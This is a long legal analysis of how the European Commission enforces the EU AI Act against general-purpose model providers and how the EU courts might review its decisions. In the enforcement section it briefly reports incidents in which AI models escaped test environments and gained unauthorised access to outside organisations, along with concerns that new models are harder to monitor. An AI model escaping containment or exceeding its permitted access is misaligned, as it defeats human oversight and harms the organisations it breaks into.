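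The AI Act does not draw this distinction. Under Article 91, providers must supply the information, and the Commission can fine those that do not. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, also announced that the requests would become "mandatory" in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A court that looks at a request's substance rather than its title would probably treat it as binding. The best argument against this is that Article 91 requires the Commission to warn providers about fines for wrong or incomplete answers, but not about fines for not answering.

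The label matters because of the deadline for a challenge. If the first requests were binding and reached providers on 24 August 2026, that deadline passed on 3 November. Such a challenge can succeed, at least in competition law. In HeidelbergCement (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a request for a very large amount of information because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely.

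If the information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the Commission to request access to the model, including its source code. The procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026 call this request a decision, which removes most of the doubt about whether a provider can challenge it. A provider also has a good reason to sue at once because, as with the confidential documents in competition cases, a later judgment could not undo the disclosure of its most valuable secrets. The evaluation's findings are different, since they bind nobody until the Commission acts on them.

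The Commission can then request under Article 93 that the provider comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare the matter closed. The provider will seldom challenge commitments it offered itself, but other companies might. When the diamond producer De Beers committed to stop buying from its Russian competitor Alrosa, Alrosa challenged the Commission's decision. Alrosa finally lost in 2010, but the courts accepted that it could sue. A business that has built its products on a model could be in a similar position if the commitments require the provider to switch off a function the business depends on.

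A campaign group that thought the Commission too lenient would find it much harder to bring a challenge, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the internal review that environmental organisations can request.

As a last step, the Commission can fine a provider under *Article 101* of the AI Act. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, refused access to the model or failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over the amount.

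### Can a "request" be binding?

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission "may request" providers to take measures. People are normally free to refuse a request, and EU courts do not review recommendations. The rest of the provision supports reading the request as non-binding, because it uses the words "by decision" only for commitments. Article 93 also lacks the sentence in Articles 91 and 92 that obliges the provider to supply what the Commission asks for.

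The case for binding effect is stronger, because failure to comply with a requested measure is a separate ground for a fine. For example, the Commission might request that a company with a turnover of €20 billion withdraw a model from the EU market by 1 March. If the company refuses, it risks a fine of up to €600 million, even if the Commission never proves that it broke any other rule. The request therefore changes the company's legal position, even if the Commission does not call it binding.

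The Commission might reply that the company can refuse the request and contest it later, when challenging the fine. That would protect the company poorly, because it would have to choose between losing its European customers and risking €600 million on its lawyers being right. The Court of Justice has usually been reluctant to make people break a rule to test it.

In practice, a provider is safer suing straight away than waiting for the courts to settle the point. EU law normally bars a company from contesting an act in a later case if it could clearly have challenged that act in time. A provider that sues too early loses its legal costs, but one that waits too long may lose its only chance to argue that the withdrawal was unjustified.

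The Act gives providers some protection before the measure takes effect. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision, which gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, the general law on unsafe products. That article requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally to hear the company first, giving it at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible and then promptly review the measure.

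### Alerts from the scientific panel

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a panel of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter.

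An alert could damage a company's reputation and share price, but it does not oblige the company or the Commission to do anything, so a provider cannot challenge it directly. If the Commission later relies on the alert in a decision, the provider can challenge the alert, for instance by arguing that the panel lacked the relevant expertise, as in the microscope case.

Inaction after a panel alert is harder to challenge, because the word "may" leaves the Commission free to do nothing and nobody outside it has an obvious way to force it to act. If the Commission then took a decision that contradicted the panel, such as closing a case, the Pfizer rule on departing from expert advice would still apply.

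### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

Providers can choose whether to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes how to comply with the Act. According to the annotated text *Article 55*, a provider of a systemic-risk model that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of compliance. Signing therefore makes it easier to show compliance. The Commission must also take a provider's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

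Those advantages put some pressure on companies to sign, but signing is not legally required. A provider that refuses has the same duties as before, and it can challenge the Commission for wrongly rejecting its alternative means of compliance. This would change if the Commission approved a code by an implementing act under Article 56, which would give the code general validity in the EU.

The Commission has also published guidelines on who counts as a provider and when a model reaches the market. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* uses them to classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. Guidelines like these can decide in practice which companies fall under the Act, yet a company cannot bring an action for annulment against them. In a 2021 case on guidelines from the European Banking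 Authority, the Court of Justice held that such documents have no binding effect, but added that national courts may still ask it to rule on their validity. Such requests may be rare here, because the Commission, not national authorities, enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

A provider challenging an individual decision can always argue that the Commission misread the Act in its guidelines. The guidelines can also help the provider, because after Alpharma the Commission would struggle to fine a company for doing what they permit.

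### The 2026 procedural regulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets detailed rules on evaluations and fines. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it came into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers did.

The Commission can ask for much more access to a model than an ordinary customer has. It can ask for the source code, the model weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), the infrastructure that runs the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may require the provider to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and a court can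 check whether it is. A provider could argue, for instance, that the Commission did not need the weights to find out whether the model gives dangerous answers.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their ties to any provider over at least the previous 12 months, including contracts and shared ownership, staff or resources. The provider can submit reasoned observations on an expert's independence or competence, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that either is lacking. This standard is very hard to meet for a company that knows little about the expert. It does not limit later court review, since the duty of care requires impartial and competent expertise regardless.

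If the Commission intends to impose a fine, it opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings, the counterpart of the statement of objections in competition cases. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words in total. Annexes do not count towards this limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The Commission can extend the deadline on a reasoned request, but otherwise it may ignore late submissions.

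The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with confidential passages blacked out. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted file. They may not pass on what they read, and for three years after the investigation they must report any job they take with the provider or a competitor. In exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold documents even from them.

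This formalises the data room that the Commission used in the UPS merger case, but it may work less well for AI models. UPS could hire an outside economist to check an econometric model because many economists know the method. With an AI model, the people who can best tell whether an odd test result comes from a flaw in the model or in the test are often the provider's own engineers, who built it. The outside experts have one week to ask for a version that they can show to those engineers.

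The regulation also excludes internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel from the file. But an implementing regulation cannot reduce the rights in Article 41 of the Charter, so after the UPS case the Commission could hardly use this exclusion to withhold the method of a test it bases its findings on.

### What industry objected to

The Commission had published a draft in March 2026 and invited comments until 9 April. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, criticised most of the draft, and some of its criticisms had an effect.

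The draft gave providers at least 14 days to reply, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe asked for four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, and the final text gives three weeks. CCIA Europe also complained that providers could not object to an expert. They now can, but only through the observations described above. The association also quoted a power to make providers "disable and remove" logging, which it said would conflict with their cybersecurity duties. The final text mentions only disabling logging, and only as far as necessary. It keeps the 50-page limit.

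The association also opposed appointing experts from the scientific panel, arguing that the panel's job is to raise alerts and that the Act gives it no role in evaluations. The claim about evaluations is wrong, because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose evaluators from the panel. The point about alerts is stronger, because an expert who has told the Commission that a model is dangerous has a reason to find that it is, and a provider could use this to question whether the evaluation was impartial. The Commission can easily avoid this problem by appointing someone else.

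CCIA Europe wanted tighter limits on access to the file, so that competitors' advisers would not see its members' source code. Those members would want wide access if they were facing a fine themselves. The system of named outside advisers is a compromise between these two interests, and probably no compromise would satisfy a company in both positions.

### Does the Act allow interim measures?

CCIA Europe's most serious objection concerned Article 5(3), which the Commission kept. That provision allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning one based on a first look at the evidence, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. CCIA Europe argued that the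 AI Act grants no such power over models, and that the Commission cannot give itself one.

The text of the regulation supports the objection. Its preamble relies in particular on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act. The first authorises the Commission to lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations. The second covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order to take a product off the market is not an arrangement for evaluating it, and it is difficult to describe as a safeguard for the company that receives it. The recitals do not explain the power. One mentions that the Commission may "request measures" before opening proceedings, which is the language of Article 93.

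Under Article 291 TFEU, the Commission may adopt acts that implement a law, but the Court of Justice has held that these acts may not amend or supplement it. When the EU's legislators want the Commission to have interim powers, they usually write them into the law, as they did in the main competition regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act does not mention such powers, and the omission looks deliberate compared with those laws.

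The Commission could argue that its power under Article 93 to have a model withdrawn implies a power to do so urgently. The Court of Justice's 1980 judgment in Camera Care gives this argument reasonable support. A British camera shop had asked the Commission for interim measures against a manufacturer that refused to supply it. The competition regulation of the time did not mention such measures, but the Court held that the Commission could take them, because a decision ending an infringement might otherwise come too late to be useful.

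In Camera Care, the Court allowed only temporary measures, in cases of serious and irreparable damage or of a situation intolerable for the public interest, and the company kept its procedural rights. Article 5(3) does not limit how long an order may last, require the damage to be irreparable or mention a hearing. CCIA Europe asked for a right to be heard, which Article 94 of the Act arguably already provides, and the Commission would be wise to respect it. The wording of Article 5(3) closely resembles Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation, which allows a hearing to be postponed in urgent cases. The Commission may therefore have turned a reason for postponing a hearing into a reason for acting.

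There is also a gap in enforcement, because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. To fine a provider that defied an interim order, the Commission would probably have to present the order as an Article 93 measure. That would weaken its case for needing Article 5(3), since it would suggest that the provision adds little.

A company could raise all this through a plea of illegality in an action against an interim order. A direct action against the regulation would probably have failed, because Article 5(3) affects a provider only when the Commission takes a further decision under it. The time limit for a direct action ended in mid-October 2026. It is still unclear whether anyone brought one, because the Official Journal publishes notices of new cases only some weeks after they are filed.

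If the plea succeeded, the court would annul the order, but the Commission could still request the model's withdrawal under Article 93 itself, after hearing the provider or, in a real emergency, before hearing it. The companies would mainly gain a clearer procedure.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. On 24 August it asked model developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received the requests. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office, found the requests more complicated than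 their title suggested.

Two incidents from the summer soon drew most of the attention. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

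In November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a subject the scientific panel had discussed at a special meeting on 9 October. Several civil society groups meanwhile urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers if necessary, including removing models from the market.

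In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The proceedings could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

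### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Any decision about these incidents will face the objection that the AI Act does not apply to research. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape their testing environment.

Article 2(8), in the current text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before their release from the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that an incident in a laboratory test, however serious, is a matter for the police and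 civil courts, not the AI Office.

Whether that works depends first on which model was under test. The exclusion ends when the provider places the model on the market, so it would not protect a provider that was testing a model it already sold in the EU. The harder case is a model that nobody outside the company had yet used. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as on the market if the provider builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. The exception for purely internal use does not cover systemic-risk models. This reading helps the Commission only if the provider had put such a system into service. When a company builds a system for its own use, the Act requires that use to be "in the Union", and a test on servers in California would not clearly qualify.

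The Commission could also point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of their models. That word would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The most likely way to reconcile the provisions is that the duty begins when a model reaches the market but then covers how the provider developed it. On that reading, the Commission could examine an incident with a model that the company later released, but not one with a model it abandoned.

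The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. A laboratory that meant to keep its model inside a simulation was not conducting such a trial, even if the model got out and broke into a real company.

The wording of Article 2(8) supports the companies' reading, at least for models they never released. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since some of the risks that Article 55 addresses arise before release. EU judges consider both wording and purpose, and they would decide this question of law for themselves.

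If the Commission opens proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot challenge the opening in court. They could raise the exemption only against an act that binds them, such as a decision requesting access to a model, a measure under Article 93 or, eventually, a fine. The exemption would be a weak ground for challenging a request for information, because the Commission could reply that it needs the answers to find out whether the model was already on the market.

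## Review of a decision that a model poses systemic risk

The EU courts have not yet reviewed a decision that an AI model poses systemic risk, but they have reviewed similar decisions about large online platforms. The Commission designates those platforms under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and other online harms. Under both laws, designation depends largely on the size of a platform's audience. Companies have disputed the audience count, the rule behind it, the Commission's refusal to consider other factors, and the kind of legal act the Commission used to set the counting method. An AI provider could adapt each of these arguments.

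### Two routes into the category

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model is automatically classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, which gives the legislators' explanation of the rule, the count of training operations includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). A company that uses 0.9 × 10^25 operations for the main training run and 0.2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning has therefore exceeded the threshold of 10^25.

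The other route is a decision by the Commission that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by Prighter, lists criteria the Commission must take into account, including the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data, the computation used, the types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines this criterion for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

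The Commission could therefore try to designate a fairly ordinary model because 40,000 European companies use it. The provider would have a good legal objection, since the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and a popular model without them arguably cannot pose systemic risk. The Commission could answer that Article 51 mentions equivalent "impact" as well as capabilities, and that Recital 111 treats reach as a separate reason for classification. Judges would settle this question of law themselves, and the Commission would be safer relying on capabilities too.

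### A threshold from 2023

The legislators expected the threshold to change. They called computation one of several approximations of capability, and Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

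The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

The presumption becomes less accurate as its threshold ages, because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones of its time. If the computation used to train the leading models grows fourfold every year, a model that matches today's leaders will have used only one sixty-fourth as much as the leaders three years from now. Under the presumption, it would still count as one of the most advanced.

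A provider could argue that the Commission has breached its duty to update the threshold. But the words "when necessary" leave the Commission some discretion over timing, and the judges could reply that providers of weaker models can rebut the presumption. The threshold's age is probably more useful as an argument in that rebuttal.

### What a provider has to show

A provider that seeks an exception under Article 52 must show that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of proof on the provider and describe what it should submit.

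A provider plans its training computation long before training ends, so it may have to notify the Commission before the model exists. The Commission therefore accepts forecasts of benchmark results, including extrapolations from smaller models, as well as actual scores. It strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, its training methods and the tools it is expected to use. It will also consider how far the training computation exceeds the threshold.

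A provider may instead accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, which is sensible because a company could otherwise use its safety filters to escape the duty to maintain them.

The Commission promises to send the provider a draft of any refusal in advance, give access to the file and state its reasons. If it accepts the provider's arguments, the model stops being classified as posing systemic risk when the Commission informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so presenting arguments does not suspend those duties. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. A provider that receives no answer could formally call on the Commission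 to act and, after two more months without a response, sue it for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU.

Providers have the right to ask for reassessment after six months only if the Commission designated their model under Annex XIII. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model was classified because it met the computing threshold, although such a model can fall behind the most advanced models just as quickly. That provider would probably have to rely on a general rule of EU law that an institution must re-examine a decision when substantial new facts emerge.

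### TikTok tries to rebut a presumption

The closest precedent is the challenge by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to its designation as a "gatekeeper" under the DMA. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched position. The DMA presumes that a company meets these conditions if it reaches thresholds that include a market value of €75 billion or EU turnover of €7.5 billion, along with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users. As under the AI Act, a company that reaches the thresholds can argue that it is an exception.

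In *Bytedance v Commission* (General Court, 2024), Bytedance did not dispute the figures. It argued that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, that its market value came mainly from China, and that TikTok lacked a network of linked services like Meta's. It also argued that many TikTok users also used other platforms and that advertisers were barely engaged.

The Commission had rejected these arguments without opening a market investigation, the longer inquiry that the DMA provides for cases of serious doubt. The General Court held that evidence need not be numerical, as long as it relates directly to the presumptions. It found that the Commission erred in law by dismissing the low EU turnover as irrelevant, since that fact could have counted in combination with others.

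The court upheld ByteDance's designation because the error could not have changed the result. ByteDance could use money earned in China to strengthen its position in Europe, and TikTok had grown quickly to 125 million users in 2022, about 2.8 times the threshold. The court also held that a service can be an important gateway without belonging to a wider network.

ByteDance argued that mere doubts were enough to justify an investigation. The court inferred a higher standard from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA. The company had to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions were in question, but it did not have to disprove them conclusively.

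The judgment came eight months after ByteDance requested an expedited procedure. The company had offered to drop some of its pleas to help get the request granted. An AI provider could also have to choose between a faster judgment and keeping all its pleas, since its model may be obsolete before an ordinary case ends.

In its appeal, ByteDance argues that the General Court made the presumptions impossible to rebut in practice and replaced the Commission's reasoning with its own, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 26 September 2024 by Bytedance Ltd* (2024). It also objects that the court did not annul the decision even though the Commission had breached ByteDance's rights of defence. Courthouse News reported that at the May 2026 hearing, ByteDance's lawyers said a law meant for entrenched companies was catching fast-growing challengers. The Commission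 replied that TikTok's growth was the reason to act early.

Advocate General Biondi proposed on 15 October 2026 that the Court of Justice dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi kept the standard of a "high degree of plausibility", but that the Court had asked him to address only part of the appeal. The Court had not yet given its judgment at that point.

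### The missing word in the AI Act

Article 52 of the AI Act uses the word "exceptionally" but not "manifestly". The Commission nevertheless writes in its guidelines that it will ask whether a provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider could object that the Commission has copied a stricter test from the DMA. Schrepel notes that Biondi cited no judgment for a rule of competition law. If judges derive the DMA's standard from its wording, they will probably start with the AI Act's wording too.

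That wording could also hurt the provider. Article 52 requires it to demonstrate that the model does not pose systemic risks, which sounds harder than calling a presumption into question. The AI Act also provides no market investigation in which the Commission could resolve remaining doubts, so the Commission's answer to the provider's first set of arguments is normally final. A provider might therefore prefer the guidelines to the Act, and could cite Alpharma to hold the Commission to them.

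### Disputes over the count and the rule

The DSA imposes its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and a company that meets this threshold cannot argue that it is an exception. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI can therefore be regulated under the DSA based on how many people use ChatGPT, and under the AI Act based on how many operations were used to train the model behind it.

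Zalando, a German online fashion shop, disputed the Commission's count of its users. It sells its own goods and lets other sellers offer theirs through a Partner Programme, and it argued that only the programme was an online platform, according to eucrim's *Case T-348/23*. The General Court dismissed its case on 3 September 2025, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025) reports. The judges accepted the distinction between the two businesses, but Zalando could not separate the users who had seen other sellers' offers from those who had not. The Commission could therefore count all 83 million, as Digital Watch's *CJEU confirms Zalando’s status as very large online platform under DSA* explains.

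An AI provider could lose for a similar reason. If it cannot separate the computation that went into a model from the computation it used for unrelated experiments, the Commission may count all of it. Good records kept during training would help it more than an expert report written afterwards.

The General Court rejected Zalando's arguments on legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality, because large platforms can help spread dangerous or illegal goods. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that there was no common method for counting users. It also insisted that its curated shop posed no systemic risk, according to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*.

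In T-367/23, Amazon used a plea of illegality to challenge the rule itself, arguing that online marketplaces do not pose systemic risks and that including them violated fundamental rights such as the freedom to conduct a business. The General Court dismissed the action in November 2025, holding that the legislators had broad discretion and had made no manifest error in deciding that marketplaces of that size may pose such risks. Amazon said it would appeal.

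A similar challenge to the 10^25 threshold would probably fail too. The legislators acknowledged that computation is only an approximation, and they softened the rule by allowing providers to rebut the presumption, which the DSA does not allow.

### A method in the wrong kind of act

The Commission lost two related cases a week after the Zalando judgment. The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay an annual fee for their supervision, and the fee depends partly on their number of users. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the same individual decisions that fixed the fees for 2023.

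In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and a parallel judgment for Meta (T-55/24), the General Court annulled these decisions. The method was an essential part of the calculation, so the Commission should have laid it down in a delegated act, a general measure that the Parliament or the Council can block. The court kept the effects of the decisions in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the form, which meant the companies won no immediate refund.

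A provider could cite the fee judgments against the Commission under the AI Act, because Article 51 also provides for delegated acts to supplement the benchmarks and indicators of capability. For example, if the Commission rejected a provider's arguments because it considers that any model scoring above 60% on five chosen tests has high-impact capabilities, it would be applying a general rule that the Parliament and the Council had no opportunity to block.

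The Commission could defend its decision more easily if it explained why this model's scores, together with the other evidence, show high capabilities. Article 51 requires an evaluation based on appropriate tools, and it calls for delegated acts only when necessary. The provider would have to show that the Commission had gone beyond judging a single case.

### A model with modest scores

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It submits results from three public benchmarks, on which the model answers 71%, 64% and 58% of the questions correctly. The leading models score between 80% and 90% on all three. The Commission refuses to exempt the model because its training used three times the threshold number of operations, and because the benchmarks do not measure what the model can do with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

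| Question | Review by the court |
|---|---|
| Did training take more than 10^25 operations? | Full: facts, and the law on what to count |
| What does it mean to "match" the "most advanced models"? | Full: law |
| Did the Commission demand too much proof? | Full: law |
| Did the company see the draft refusal and the evidence behind it? | Full: procedure |
| Do three benchmarks show the model's general ability? | Manifest error |
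| How much do tools add to that ability? | Manifest error |
| Is the model close enough to the leaders? | Manifest error, once the court has settled the meaning of the words |

Even where the standard is manifest error, the court would apply the Tetra Laval test to the evidence. Some checks, such as whether a benchmark had enough questions, need only simple statistics and no knowledge of how the model works. On a benchmark of 100 questions, luck in the choice of questions can easily shift a score by four or five points, so a model that scores 71% may be as good as one that scores 78%. With 2,000 questions, the typical shift is about one point, and the same gap would be strong evidence of a real difference.

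The Commission could also question how the company ran the tests. Companies normally want high scores, but one that seeks an exemption benefits from low ones, and could get them by limiting the model's time or tools. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues more generally that providers make judgments about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible. A provider seeking an exemption would also make its evidence more convincing by disclosing them.

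The Commission would have to explain in its refusal why the low scores did not call the presumption into question. It would need to identify the models it used for comparison and say why it considered this one close to them. After the titanium dioxide judgment, it would also have to show that it had considered each relevant factor. If it ran its own tests, it would have to disclose the method in time for the company to comment, under the UPS judgment.

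The Commission could reply that 3 × 10^25 operations is far above the threshold, but this argument is weaker than it was in the TikTok case, where a similar multiple counted heavily against ByteDance. The number of users is part of what makes a platform an important gateway, whereas computation is only an indirect sign of what a model can do. Benchmarks measure ability more directly. If the leading models took 10^27 operations to train, this one used 3% as much, which supports the company's case.

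The court would probably annul a refusal that relied only on computation, because such a refusal would make the presumption almost impossible to rebut. In Elf Aquitaine, a cartel case, the Court objected to much the same thing. The argument about tools is much stronger, and the judges would probably uphold the assessment if the Commission had evidence that models of this kind improve greatly when they can use tools. The company should therefore have tested the model with tools before it applied.

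### Does the category turn uncertainty into law?

Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, thinks the category of systemic risk is itself the problem. In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), he argues that legislators added it to the Act late, after ChatGPT appeared, without knowing what dangers such models posed, and that they made this uncertainty a permanent part of the law.

Carey finds the definition of high-impact capabilities circular because it measures advanced models against advanced models. The computing threshold does not identify the dangers the law is meant to prevent. It can exclude a smaller model that controls critical infrastructure and include a larger one that poses no systemic risk. A model can also become more capable without more training, by using more computing when it answers questions, and the threshold does not account for this. He concludes that the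 threshold only postpones the decision about which risks matter, and that providers make much of that decision because they help to write the code of practice and assess their own models.

Carey says it is unclear whether the Commission must apply all the criteria in Annex XIII or may choose among them. Under the Annex, the Commission "shall" take them into account, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so it cannot apply only the ones it prefers, although neither text gives the criteria weights. His objection that the threshold misses dangerous smaller models is also less serious than it seems, because the Commission can designate them.

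The precautionary principle is a broader answer, because it allows the Commission to act while the science is unsettled, as it did in the Bayer case. Classification is also much milder than a ban, since it mainly adds the Article 55 duties, which are a reasonable way to learn more about an uncertain danger.

That reply deals with uncertainty about the risk but not about the rule. Bayer did not know how many bees its products would kill, but it knew which uses the Commission had restricted. A provider close to the frontier may not know whether its model is among the "most advanced", and the Commission says in its guidelines that this level will rise over time. Precaution does not justify a rule that companies cannot understand. The computing threshold helps because, despite its scientific faults, a provider can estimate in advance whether its model will meet it.

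The precautionary principle also requires institutions to revise their measures as knowledge improves. The longer the Commission keeps a figure that critics consider outdated, the less it can rely on the principle to defend that figure.

### Wider discretion or a weaker decision

An open definition gives the Commission more freedom to choose which factors to emphasise, such as autonomy in one case and reach in another. A provider will find it hard to prove that a different weighting was the only plausible one. Leonelli's finding that judges tend to let decisions stand when no numerical limit exists suggests that courts would respect this freedom.

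However, the Commission has discretion only in applying the definition, and the courts decide what its words mean. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the Court held that "most advanced" covers only the few best models at a given time, many of the models above 10^25 could leave the category through the rebuttal procedure, however carefully the Commission had reasoned. The vague wording therefore creates a risk that the Commission will lose on a point of law, and a precise rule would remove most of that risk.

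They also require the Commission to explain more. When a law sets a clear numerical threshold, a decision can be short, as with Zalando and its 83 million users. Under Annex XIII, the Commission has to say which criteria mattered, how it measured them and why they outweighed the others, and the provider can challenge each answer. The openness of the criteria would therefore help the Commission most when it had investigated thoroughly, while a hurried designation would be the most vulnerable to challenge.

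The Commission could reduce this risk by adopting a delegated act that names the benchmarks, sets the levels and updates the computing threshold. It would lose some freedom in individual cases and have to revise the list as models improved, but its decisions could refer to a published rule. That would also answer part of Carey's criticism and remove the objection that Meta and TikTok used successfully.

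## Review of an order to restrict or withdraw a model, and of a fine

A provider that loses a dispute over classification has extra duties but can keep selling its model, while one that has to withdraw its model loses its European customers, probably for good. No EU court has yet reviewed a request for withdrawal under Article 93 of the AI Act, so this section uses a hypothetical case to show how the review might go.

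The AI Office tests a model that has been on sale in the EU for five months. The model gets hacking tools and ten attempts at each of 40 simulated company networks, and it breaks into 22. The provider's safety documentation reports 6 out of 40, with one attempt at each, and adds that filters and account checks would stop most misuse of the real product. The Commission consults twelve members of the scientific panel. Seven think the model gives attackers serious help, and five think it mostly speeds up work that skilled attackers can already do. After hearing the provider, the Commission requests that it withdraw the model from the EU market within 14 days, and the provider sues.

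The older judgments and the wording of the Act are real, but every prediction about how judges would apply them to this request is an inference.

### Did the provider see the evaluation?

Under Article 92, in the text published by the European Commission, the AI Office may evaluate a model only after consulting the AI Board, which represents the Member States. If the Office skipped this step, the provider could plead infringement of an essential procedural requirement. The EU courts would probably accept that plea, because they have usually treated compulsory consultation as such a requirement.

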